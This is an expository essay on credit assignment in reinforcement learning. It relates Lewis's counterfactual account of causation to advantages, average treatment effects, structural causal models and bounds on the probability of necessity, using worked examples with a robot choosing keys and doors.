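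Later researchers have also studied policies by disturbing their actions. Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, rank groups of states because they doubt that a single state matters much by itself. *RICE* (2024) uses the StateMask method, which trains a second neural network to find steps where the agent can act at random without changing its final reward. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add small random shifts to a trained policy's actions and learn which patterns of behaviour explain the changes in total reward. They found that one policy for swinging up a pendulum did better clockwise than counterclockwise, even though the task is symmetrical.

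Similar ideas also appear in work on training. *CARL* (2025) updates a policy only on actions taken in states where it rates the choice as critical, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that an action's credit should reflect its causal effect on the total reward.

### Four changes to Lewis's definition

Even a perfect ranking by this score might not be a ranking of causes in Lewis's sense. McNamee and Chockler's formula differs from his definition in four ways:

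1. **A yes-or-no answer becomes a degree.** The score allows us to say that one decision contributed more than another, which Lewis's definition doesn't. It can also be negative. Leaving the key scores $0.3 - 0.54 = -0.24$.

2. **An actual outcome becomes an expectation.** Lewis's test is about a prize that the robot actually won. McNamee and Chockler describe the effect as success in getting the reward, but their formula contains only expected returns. Like the advantage, the score therefore gives taking the key 0.24 even when the robot goes on to lose. Other methods work out what luck must have been like in an episode and keep it the same when they change the action. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how this attributes any difference in return to the action alone.

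3. **Absence becomes random replacement.** Lewis considers the closest worlds where the robot doesn't take the key. McNamee and Chockler have it choose at random, so it sometimes takes the key anyway. This is why the deterministic robot's decisions score only 0.5. If it had ten options at the start and only the key led to the prize, taking the key would score 0.9. Setting the action directly also avoids having to compare worlds. As *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl base their account of counterfactuals on interventions of this kind. The choice of replacement can affect the results a great deal. When Pouget and colleagues switched from repeating the previous action to acting at random, the share of steps on which the CartPole agent needed its own policy rose from 22% to 61%.

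4. **One episode becomes all episodes from the start.** Lewis keeps the actual past fixed, so if the robot has the key, we ask what would have happened at the doors with the key. Read literally, the formula averages over every way the episode could have gone, including those where the robot never had the key. If the robot took the key only once in a hundred episodes, choosing door A would score $0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.003$. In the one episode where it did have the key, going to door A would still have raised its chance of the prize by 0.3 compared with a random choice.

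## How does the score relate to an average treatment effect?

McNamee and Chockler's score is an average over many possible episodes. It is similar to the average treatment effect, which statisticians have long used to measure, for example, how much a drug improves patients' chances of recovery. For the robot's key, the average treatment effect is exactly twice the score.

### Potential outcomes

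Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a framework that he credits mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin. It starts with a population of units, which could be patients, plots of land or, for our purposes, episodes. Each unit has one potential outcome for each thing that might happen to it. In episode $u$, the robot would get reward $Y_K(u)$ if it took the key and $Y_N(u)$ if it left it. The causal effect of taking the key in that episode is

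$$Y_K(u) - Y_N(u),$$

which is 1 if the key makes the difference between winning and losing, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it costs the robot the prize.

The robot can't both take the key and leave it, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same episode. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Sometimes we can solve this problem by assuming that a thing behaves the same way every time. Someone who flicks a light switch up and down will conclude that the switch controls the light, though they would be less sure if the light had already been flickering.

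The other way round the problem is to give up on the single unit and estimate the average over all of them:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_K - Y_N] = \mathbb{E}[Y_K] - \mathbb{E}[Y_N]$$

This is the average treatment effect. Calculating the right-hand side requires only the average outcome under each action, and those averages can come from different episodes. For the original robot, with its chancy doors, the effect of taking the key is $0.78 - 0.30 = 0.48$.

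Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, an idea he finds "completely missing from Hume". This is a little unfair to Hume, since the clause that Lewis took up from him compares a cause with its absence. But Hume didn't say what would happen in the cause's place, and the size of an effect depends on that.

### Why the effect is twice the score

If $\rho$ is the probability that McNamee and Chockler's random choice takes the key, the score is

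$$0.78 - [\rho \times 0.78 + (1 - \rho) \times 0.30] = (1 - \rho) \times 0.48.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.24, half the effect, because the robot also takes the key in half of the comparison cases.

The advantage of taking the key follows the same formula, with the policy's own probability of taking it in place of $\rho$. The advantage shrinks as the robot learns to take the key more often. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0048, although the effect of taking the key rather than leaving it is still 0.48. A small advantage can therefore mean either that the decision has little effect or that the agent already chooses the better action nearly every time.

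Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many other measures of causal strength. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, compare a dozen and find that nearly all combine how likely the effect is with the cause and how likely it is without it. The table applies four of these measures to the key and to an imaginary long shot, a decision that raises the chance of a prize from 0.01 to 0.10. $p_1$ is the chance of the effect with the decision and $p_0$ the chance without it, and the agent makes each decision half the time.

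| Measure | Formula | Key | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | $p_1 - p_0$ | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Suppes | $p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_0)$ | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Cheng | $(p_1 - p_0)/(1 - p_0)$ | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Lewis, for chancy worlds | $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Eells's measure is the average treatment effect, and Suppes's is the score. The measure that Comolatti and Hoel take from Lewis's later work on chance ranks the long shot above the key, because nine in ten of the wins that follow the long shot are in excess of the number expected without it. But taking the key adds more than five times as many prizes. The plain difference seems the right measure for an agent trying to collect reward, since expected rewards can be added together, unlike ratios.

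Comolatti and Hoel also base a measure on Lewis's closest possible world. They label each state with a string of binary digits, and the closest alternative is the state whose label differs in the fewest digits. We can label actions the same way. Suppose the robot can take the key (11), take a spare key that works equally well (10), or take nothing (00). The closest alternative to taking the key is taking the spare, so taking the key has a strength of zero. If we swap the labels of the other two options, the closest alternative is taking nothing, and the strength becomes 0.62. Changing the fewest digits might be a fair version of Lewis's small miracle if the digits were the contents of the robot's memory, but we learn little about causes when an analyst picks the labels for convenience.

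All these measures require someone to choose the alternatives and their weights. Comolatti and Hoel describe three options: weight the alternatives by how often they actually occur, weight them all equally, or use only those close to what happened. The advantage uses actual frequencies, McNamee and Chockler's score uses equal weights (with a uniform random choice), and Lewis uses only the close alternatives. Comolatti and Hoel object to actual frequencies because a light switch's power over the bulb would then depend on how often people flick it. The advantage is odd in the same way, because it shrinks when the robot learns to take the key.

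### The advantage as a causal effect

The idea that the advantage is a causal effect, which Pan and Schölkopf used to separate skill from luck, comes from Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*. They start from the potential-outcome definition of an effect and notice that an agent usually has more than two actions, so it is unclear which alternative to use. Their answer is to compare an action with what normally happens in the same state:

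$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s] = q_\pi(s, a) - v_\pi(s)$$

This is the advantage. It is an average effect within one state, whereas an ordinary average treatment effect might pool many different states.

Pan and colleagues argue that the advantage captures an action's effect better than the action-value does. In their example, an agent goes up or down at each step, getting 1 for up and 0 for down, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. Suppose there are ten steps and the agent flips a coin at each. Going up at the first step has an action-value of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. If the agent then learns to go up at all the later steps, the action-value rises to 10, although the first choice has the same effect as before. The advantage of going up at the first step is 0.5 in both cases.

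The advantage isn't always this stable. Pan and colleagues expect it to vary more in tasks where actions lead to completely different branches. The robot's key is an example, since its advantage depends on which door the robot tries later.

In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues, classifying the advantage as a non-causal measure and describing action-values as statistical correlations between actions and outcomes. I think Pan and colleagues are right about averages. They assume that the agent observes the full state, so nothing hidden can influence both its choice and the reward. Under that assumption, the correlation between action and return within a state is the average effect.

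In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) drop the requirement that the agent sees the full state and define the advantage given everything the agent has observed so far. On 47 Atari games, their agent performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an established method, using a tenth of the data. This is good evidence that the advantage is useful for learning, though a quantity could be useful for learning without being causal.

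Medical statisticians had already defined effects for sequences of decisions. In the 1980s, James Robins extended potential outcomes to treatments given over time, and Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, used his framework to look for the best rule for choosing those treatments. One of her examples is Fast Track, a programme for children at risk of conduct problems. Each semester, a counsellor scored each family's functioning. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 got 8, and the rest got 4. In reinforcement learning terms, this rule is a policy, and the family's score is part of the state.

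Murphy measures a decision by its regret, which is how much worse the expected outcome is than under the best decision, assuming all later decisions are the best ones. If the robot always chooses well at the doors, leaving the key has a regret of $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. This regret is the advantage of leaving the key under the best policy, with the sign reversed. Robins's models instead compare a treatment with a fixed reference level. *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* shows that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's.

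### When can we learn the effect from records?

Suppose we have a log of 1,000 episodes in which the robot decided about the key by flipping a coin. We would expect about 390 wins in the 500 episodes with the key and 150 in the 500 without, a difference in success rates of 0.48. This difference estimates the key's average treatment effect because the coin flip is independent of how either choice would have turned out. An agent that picks its actions at random from its policy is, in effect, running a randomized experiment at every step.

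Records of other people's decisions are riskier to use. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, give the example of a doctor who prefers one treatment for sicker patients. That treatment will appear worse than another that works equally well. This is confounding, in which something (here, how sick the patient is) influences both the decision and the outcome.

Suppose a human operator decides whether the robot takes the key. Half of all days are easy and half are hard. On easy days the robot wins 98% of the time with the key and 50% without it, and on hard days 58% and 10%, so the effect is 0.48 on both kinds of day. The operator can tell which days are hard, and takes the key on 90% of them but on only 10% of easy days. The log then shows a 62% success rate with the key and 46% without it, so the key appears to add just 0.16. We can recover the 0.48 by comparing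 days of the same kind if the log records which days were easy, but without that record, more data won't correct the estimate.

Murphy rules this out with a condition she calls "no unmeasured confounders". At each step, the choice of treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, given everything recorded so far. This holds if the experimenter randomises every treatment, even if the odds depend on the patient's recorded history. For any other data, it is an assumption that usually can't be tested.

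The log must also contain the decisions we want to evaluate. If the robot took the key every time, we can't learn from the log what happens when it leaves the key. This is a limitation for well-trained agents, which may almost never try the alternatives.

When both conditions hold, Robins's G-computation formula gives the average outcome of any rule that the log covers. For two decisions it is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(d_1, d_2)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2 = d_2] \,\big|\, S_1, A_1 = d_1\big]\Big],$$

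where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are what we know before each decision, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the recorded decisions, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the ones the rule would make. We start with the last decision and work backwards, as we did to find that the key was worth 0.78. For the rule "take the key, then try door A", the formula gives 0.9, even though the original robot did this in only 40% of its episodes.

Working backwards also avoids the mistake of comparing only episodes where the robot tried the same door. The key helps by getting the robot to door A, so holding the door fixed removes the effect we want to measure. At door B, for example, the robot wins 30% of the time with or without the key, so the key would appear useless.

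### What an action tends to do, and what it did

Dawid and Musio distinguish between studying the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". They illustrate this with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases before the court. The court found the general claim unproven for doses up to 40 mg and open to consideration at 80 mg. It ruled that the individual claims had not been established.

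Suppose Juanita is deciding whether to take Lipitor. She needs to compare her chance of diabetes if she takes it with her chance if she doesn't, and good data on similar people could provide both. Now suppose she took Lipitor for three years, developed diabetes, and wants to know whether the drug caused it. She knows that both events happened but not how they are related, and to settle that we would have to know what would have happened to her without the drug.

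Dawid and Musio conclude that we need counterfactuals only for the second kind of question. They don't think Lewis has fully answered it, because asking about the closest possible world "only shifts, not solves, the problem" of deciding which world to compare with ours. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that questions of the second kind are generally much harder to investigate.

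The average treatment effect, the advantage and McNamee and Chockler's score all measure effects of causes. We can use them to decide whether the robot should take the key next time. We use Lewis's test to find causes of effects, for example to determine whether taking the key won the prize in the episode just observed. The mismatch between McNamee and Chockler's definition and their formula may not matter much for their purpose, since which decisions a simpler policy should keep depends on what the decisions generally do.

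### An average of zero

The two kinds of question can have completely different answers. Suppose a robot finds a button under a lamp that is green half the time and red half the time. The reward depends on the lamp and on whether the robot presses the button:

| Lamp | Reward if it presses | Reward if it doesn't | Effect of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

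Pressing has no effect on average, but the robot's choice decides the reward every time. Whenever the robot wins, it would have lost if it had chosen differently. Holland warned that if effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit we care about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

If the robot can see the lamp, green and red are different states, and the zero came from pooling them. For a robot that presses at random, the advantage of pressing is +0.5 on green and −0.5 on red. The robot will soon learn to press only on green and win every time.

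If the robot can't see the lamp, it will win half the time whatever it does, so pressing has an advantage of zero and there is nothing to learn. One could therefore defend averages by arguing that a policy is a general rule that has to treat all cases that look the same to the agent in the same way, so learning needs only the average over those cases.

The mathematics of training supports this reply. Many algorithms adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the expected return, and Pan and colleagues give the standard formula for that direction, which we can write as

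$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The rewards affect the direction only through the advantages. Knowing which particular wins depended on which decisions would not change the direction, although it might help to estimate the direction from fewer episodes.

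Statisticians have had much the same argument about medicine. Mueller and Pearl propose that doctors should aim to treat patients who would recover only with treatment, and avoid treating those who would recover only without it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients with a certain profile recover with treatment and 21% without it. Treating them all produces the most recoveries possible with that information. The 28-point gap equals the share of patients whom treatment would save minus the share whom it would harm. A doctor who gives extra weight to the harm may decide not to treat, and then fewer patients will recover. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise concludes that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach generally leads to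 more deaths.

Mueller and Pearl answered with an example in which, they said, only counterfactual analysis would reveal that a treatment was harmful. According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl used some of the available data only in the counterfactual analysis. Given the same data, the two methods always agree about harm under their minimal assumptions.

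The reply seems right about training, if the designers care only about how much reward the agent gets. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain a particular reward. Suppose a second machine has a button that isn't connected to anything, and a coin flip decides the prize. On both this machine and the one with the hidden lamp, the robot wins half the time whether or not it presses. The two machines produce the same logs, advantages and training updates. But every prize from the lamp machine depends on what the robot did, while no prize from the coin machine does.

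## If the environment is random, is there a fact about what would have happened?

On the lamp machine, the colour of the lamp determines what would have happened if the robot had chosen differently. The case with two doors is harder. Suppose the robot takes the key and wins through door A. Without the key it would have tried door B, with a 0.3 chance of the prize. If nothing fixes how that attempt would have gone, it is unclear whether Lewis's test has an answer. Lewis left chance out of his 1973 theory and addressed it in 1986.

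### Less by a large factor

Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, held that chance events can have causes, and that most actual causation is probably of this kind. In his example, someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter near a radioactive source, so that random clicks may set it off. However unlikely the setup makes an explosion, if the bomb does go off, that person caused it, because the explosion would have been far less likely if they had left the bomb alone.

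Lewis therefore compares chances. Suppose $c$ and $e$ both occur. Let $x$ be the chance of $e$ immediately after $c$, and $y$ the chance that $e$ would have had at that moment without $c$. Then $e$ depends causally on $c$ if $y$ is much less than $x$. By "much less" Lewis means less by a large factor, even if the difference is small. The advantage works the other way, as these three actions show:

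| Chance of the prize with the action | Chance without it | Factor | Difference | Advantage, if the policy flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For Lewis, the top two actions count the same, although one gains ten times as many prizes. The bottom action gains slightly more prizes than the one above it, but a prize that follows the bottom action doesn't depend on it, because 0.5 is not much less than 0.6.

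Lewis doesn't say how large the factor must be, so it is unclear whether the prize depends on the robot's taking the key, which raises the chance of the prize from 0.3 to 0.78, a factor of 2.6. Lewis still defines causation by chains of dependence, so we can also look for a chain from the key to the prize. Going to door A clearly depends on taking the key, which raises its chance from zero to 0.8. Going to door A then raises the chance of the prize to 0.9. That is an increase from zero if the robot would otherwise have stood still, but only from 0.3 if it would have tried door B.

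Because of chains, a cause can make its effect less likely. In Lewis's example, he throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. He caused the result, although it was more likely before he interfered. Similarly, suppose the robot would always use door A if it had the key, but it leaves the key and wins through door B. Leaving the key cut its chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.3. But the robot went to door B only because it had no key, and it would have won nothing by standing still, so leaving the key is a cause of the prize. A learner that reinforced every cause in this sense would reinforce leaving the key, which was a bad decision.

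Lewis's definition uses counterfactuals about chances, not conditional probabilities. If a robot always takes the key, the probability of winning given that it leaves the key is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. We can still ask what its chance of winning would have been if it had left the key. For the same reason, the definition works in deterministic worlds, where every chance is 1 or 0.

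### The 88% and the 3%

Lewis considers an opponent who thinks this goes too far. Suppose an effect had an 88% chance with the cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. The opponent says that without the cause, the effect either would have happened or wouldn't have, though we can't tell which. There is a 97% probability that it wouldn't have, and only in that case is the cause genuine.

Lewis denies that there are two kinds of case. If it were a fact that the effect would have happened anyway, something about the actual world would have to make it a fact. The past and the laws of nature can't do this, because a genuine chance is the uncertainty that remains after we have taken both into account. Later events can't do it either, because carrying them over into the imagined situation would give the wrong answers about ordinary cases, such as Nixon's button. The fact would have to be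 something beyond the world's history, laws and chances, and Lewis thinks one isolated intuition is a poor reason to believe in such a thing.

Lewis knew that some people had weightier reasons for believing there is a fact about what would have happened. Some theologians held that God knows what every free creature would have chosen in any situation, and some physicists assumed that a measurement nobody made would have had a definite result. Lewis didn't think we should accept these reasons. He objected less to the view of Robert Stalnaker, who also accepts that the effect either would or would not have happened. Stalnaker holds that the two counterfactuals are indeterminate and that each way of making them precise makes one or the other true, so his view needs no hidden fact.

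Lewis concedes that his opponent is right when chance is "counterfeit", meaning that details too small for anyone to detect have already determined the outcome. Those details would still have been there without the cause, and together with the laws of nature they determine what would have happened. Lewis suspected that his opponent had such cases in mind. Lewis's own argument seems right if the chance is genuine, so for credit assignment we need to know which kind of chance an agent faces.

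### What a random seed settles

A simulator normally gets its random numbers from a program that calculates them from a starting number, the seed. The seed and the agent's actions determine everything else, so the chance is counterfeit. There is therefore a fact about how a simulated episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently, and we can try to find it by rerunning the episode with the recorded seed. If the simulator took its numbers from radioactive decay instead, Lewis would say there was no such fact.

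However, this fact may depend only on how someone wrote the program. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.6 and its alternative with probability 0.5. Two programmers simulate this by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. In both programs, the action succeeds if $u$ is below 0.6. The alternative succeeds if $u$ is below 0.5 in the first program, and if $u$ is above 0.5 in the second. Both programs have the right probabilities, but if the agent takes the action and $u$ is 0.3, the alternative would also have succeeded in the first program and would have failed in the second. If the programs simulate a hospital ward, this difference need not correspond to anything about real patients.

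### Infer, change, recompute

Each of these programs is a small structural causal model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define such a model as a set of variables, an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. For a Markov decision process, the main equation is

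$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t),$$

where $U_t$ is the exogenous noise at step $t$. All the luck is in $U_t$, so once we know its value, the state and the action determine the next state.

We can then work out a counterfactual in three steps, which Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Change the action, leaving the other equations alone.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

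Suppose the agent took the action and succeeded. In both programs, $u$ must have been between 0 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. In the program where the alternative succeeds if $u$ is below 0.5, it would have succeeded for five sixths of these values, so the probability that the agent needed the action is one sixth, or 0.167. In the other program, the alternative would have failed for five sixths of them, so the probability is 0.833.

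Changing the action is much like Lewis's small miracle, since we keep everything before the action the same and don't backtrack. But we don't need Lewis's ranking of possible worlds, which may not work in a world with chance. *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) argues that Lewis's attempt to extend the ranking to such a world fails in the example of Nixon's button.

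Lewis's method and structural causal models treat luck that comes after the action differently. Lewis keeps the past and lets later events follow the laws, which may give only probabilities. A structural causal model also keeps the noise that decides whether the door hides a prize, and we infer that noise from the prize. This makes no difference if the noise stands for details that were already there. If the chance is genuine, though, the model contains what Lewis rejected, because for every value $u$ of the noise, the equation gives a definite result $f(s, a', u)$ for an action $a'$ that nobody took. The model represents the opponent's hidden fact as a variable, and whoever writes the equation decides what that fact is.

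### How far the answer can vary

We have just calculated the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an agent that took an action and succeeded would have failed with the alternative. To see how much it can vary, we sort episodes into four types by whether the action and the alternative would each succeed. Let $q$ be the share of episodes that would succeed either way. The action succeeds in 0.6 of episodes, so $0.6 - q$ succeed only with the action. The alternative succeeds in 0.5, so $0.5 - q$ succeed only with the alternative. The remaining $q - 0.1$ fail either way. No share can be negative, so $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.5.

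The value of $q$ depends on the coupling, meaning how the luck under one action relates to the luck under the other. The table shows the two extremes and the independent case. Credit here is the actual result minus the expected result of the other action under the same noise, so the credit for a success is the probability of necessity.

| Coupling | Succeeds either way ($q$) | Only with the action | Only with the alternative | Fails either way | Credit for a success | Credit for a failure |
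|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck helps both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposite luck | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.833 | −1 |

The average credit is 0.1 in every row. With independent luck, for example, it is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, counterfactual results for single episodes average out to the expected result of the other policy, whichever compatible model is used. But the models distribute the credit among episodes very differently. In the bottom row, every failure with the action would have been a success without it, while in the top row none would have.

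The same reasoning works for any two success rates, $p_1$ with the action and $p_0$ with the alternative, provided that the agent's choice is independent of the noise. The probability of necessity is $(p_1 - q)/p_1$. The share $q$ can't exceed either success rate, and it must be at least $p_1 + p_0 - 1$, or the four types would add up to more than 1. This gives

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

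If the luck is independent, the probability is simply $1 - p_0$.

The lower bound depends only on the ratio of the two chances, which is what matters in Lewis's definition. If the chance would have been ten times smaller without the action, the probability of necessity is at least 0.9 under any coupling. With chances of 88% and 3%, as in the dispute, the probability of necessity is between 0.966 and 1. The opponent's 97% assumes independent luck, but no other assumption would change it much. Lewis and his opponent therefore disagree about what exists, but they would give an action nearly the same credit in any clear case of chancy causation.

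The bounds are also fairly close for the robot's most common winning episode, in which it took the key and won through door A. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.3$, the probability that it needed the key is between 0.67 and 0.78. For the lamp and coin machines, both success rates are 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1 and don't narrow the probability at all.

Tian and Pearl derived sharp bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), meaning that some model compatible with the data reaches each end. They point out that the answer depends on the mechanism even when there is no confounding. Repeating a randomized experiment doesn't narrow the range, because the experiment only measures $p_1$ and $p_0$. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how a computer can also find the bounds, by searching all the mixtures of episode types that fit the data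 for the largest and smallest values.

Records of a better-informed player can still narrow the range. Suppose someone who can see the lamp plays the lamp machine and wins every time. Blind play shows that not pressing loses in half of all episodes. The player won those episodes too, so they must have pressed, and pressing must have made the difference. A robot that presses blindly wins only half the time, so all its wins must have come in such episodes. On the coin machine, the same person would win half the time and we would learn nothing. Tian and Pearl's bounds for combined data, set out in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026), give the same result. The share of episodes where pressing wins and not pressing loses is at least the player's success rate minus the success rate without pressing, here $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

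### Choosing a coupling

Researchers who want a single number have to assume a coupling. With two outcomes, a common choice is monotonicity, the assumption that the action with the higher success rate never fails where the other would have succeeded. Monotonicity corresponds to the top row of the table, so the probability of necessity is 0.167. Oberst and Sontag describe such assumptions as plausible but untestable.

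A step in a Markov decision process often has more than two possible outcomes, which makes it easy to write a model that gives strange results. In Oberst and Sontag's example, one action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent takes the first action and lands in state 2. One way of assigning random numbers to states implies that the other action would have led to state 3, and another way implies state 4. State 3 is odd because the other action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

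They rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from the observed one to another only if the change of action raises the other's probability by a larger factor. One model that meets the condition is the Gumbel-max model:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \left\{\log P(j \mid S_t, A_t) + g_j\right\}, \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

The Gumbel-max model gives each possible next state $j$ a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus $g_j$, and the state with the highest score occurs. The bonus is calculated from a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1, using a formula that makes each state occur with the right probability. To work out a counterfactual, we draw many sets of bonuses and keep only those that produce the observed state. We then recompute the scores with the other action's probabilities and see which state scores highest.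 With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the model also gives 0.167 in our example.

Oberst and Sontag tried this on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They trained a treatment policy on 1,000 recorded cases, with the patients' glucose levels and diabetes left out. Standard evaluation rated the policy above the simulated physicians, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic overall, but it also picked out individual patients, including the 10% who had died and whom the policy would supposedly have saved. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a mistake that a doctor could spot by reading the patient's chart. The counterfactuals were wrong about what would have happened, but they were useful for choosing which cases to check.

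Li, Lee and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assume independence instead. When they simulate an alternative episode, they reuse a step's observed outcome if the state and action match those in the real episode, and otherwise draw a new one. The probability of necessity in our example is then 0.5, three times the Gumbel-max figure. They say this assumption constrains only how we represent the decision process, not the process itself, because independent noise can always generate the same probabilities.

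This is true, but credit for a single action depends on the representation. Suppose the robot picks up the key and then wins through door B. Without the key, it would have tried the same door with the same 0.3 chance of winning, and it is natural to think the prize would still have been there. The Gumbel-max model gives this result, so the key gets no credit. Under independence, not having the key puts the robot in a different state, so we redraw the random outcome at door B. The robot now loses with probability 0.7, so the key gets a credit of 0.7 even though it did not change the chance of winning.

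One of Li and colleagues' examples has a similar problem. The agent receives a reward of 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if it chooses action 1. They give the action's effect as exactly 1, with no variance, which requires the coin to land the same way under both actions. But unless the coin counts as part of the state, their independence rule requires flipping it again for the other action. An agent that got heads and chose action 1 would then receive an average credit of 51. They do list the exclusion of shared noise among their method's limitations.

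Training is less sensitive to the choice because it needs only averages, and Li and colleagues prove that their credits leave the expected direction of a policy update unchanged. But any answer to whether a particular decision caused a particular reward depends partly on an assumption that no experiment on the agent can check.

### Reporting the whole range

The alternative is to give the bounds. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) object that most earlier work relied on one model, usually Gumbel-max, although many others fit the same process. In principle we could search all of them, but the noise needs a separate value for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. With only five states and two actions, that is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million values. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces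 to short formulas. Without further assumptions, these formulas give the same range for our example, 0.167 to 0.833.

Ranges this wide add up over many steps, so Lally and colleagues normally make two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, and the second is that the observed outcome is at least as likely in the imagined case as it would ordinarily be there, while outcomes that were possible but didn't happen are no more likely than usual. Together these narrow the range in our example to between 0.167 and 0.5, and rule out every coupling where good luck for one action tends to be bad luck for the other. They apply stability only to the outcome that actually occurred. If we also required it for the failures that might have occurred, the only possible value would be 0.167.

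In their tests, the width of the range depended mostly on how random the environment was. With both assumptions, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a much more random version. Without the assumptions, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.65. This suggests that in nearly deterministic tasks we can often say what would have happened without choosing a coupling, while in very random ones the answer may depend mostly on which coupling we choose.

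Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to ask which policy would have done better in an observed episode. They chose the policy whose worst result across the compatible models was best. In the more random grid world, this cautious policy sometimes kept the agent's actual actions because no change was sure to help. Policies based on the Gumbel-max model sometimes did better but could do far worse. In the sepsis task, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the cautious policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max ones.

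These methods require the true transition probabilities, which we rarely know. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, widen the bounds to allow for probabilities estimated from limited data. They look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have raised the expected return to a chosen level in every model that fits the data. In their example, the best estimate implies that a different dose at one step would have saved a patient with sepsis. Other estimates that fit the data equally well imply that the patient would have died whatever the dose at that step, so changing that dose alone doesn't qualify.

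## How do learning algorithms estimate an action's contribution from experience?

Calculating what would have happened requires a model of the environment, which most learning agents don't have. They have a record of what they observed, what they did and what reward they received in each episode. The oldest way to assign credit from such a record is to give most of the credit for a reward to the decisions closest to it in time.

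### Credit by closeness in time

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton presented in 1988, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state. After every step, the agent calculates how wrong its last estimate now looks:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

It then changes $V(S_t)$ by $\alpha\delta_t$, where the step size $\alpha$ is a positive number, usually small.

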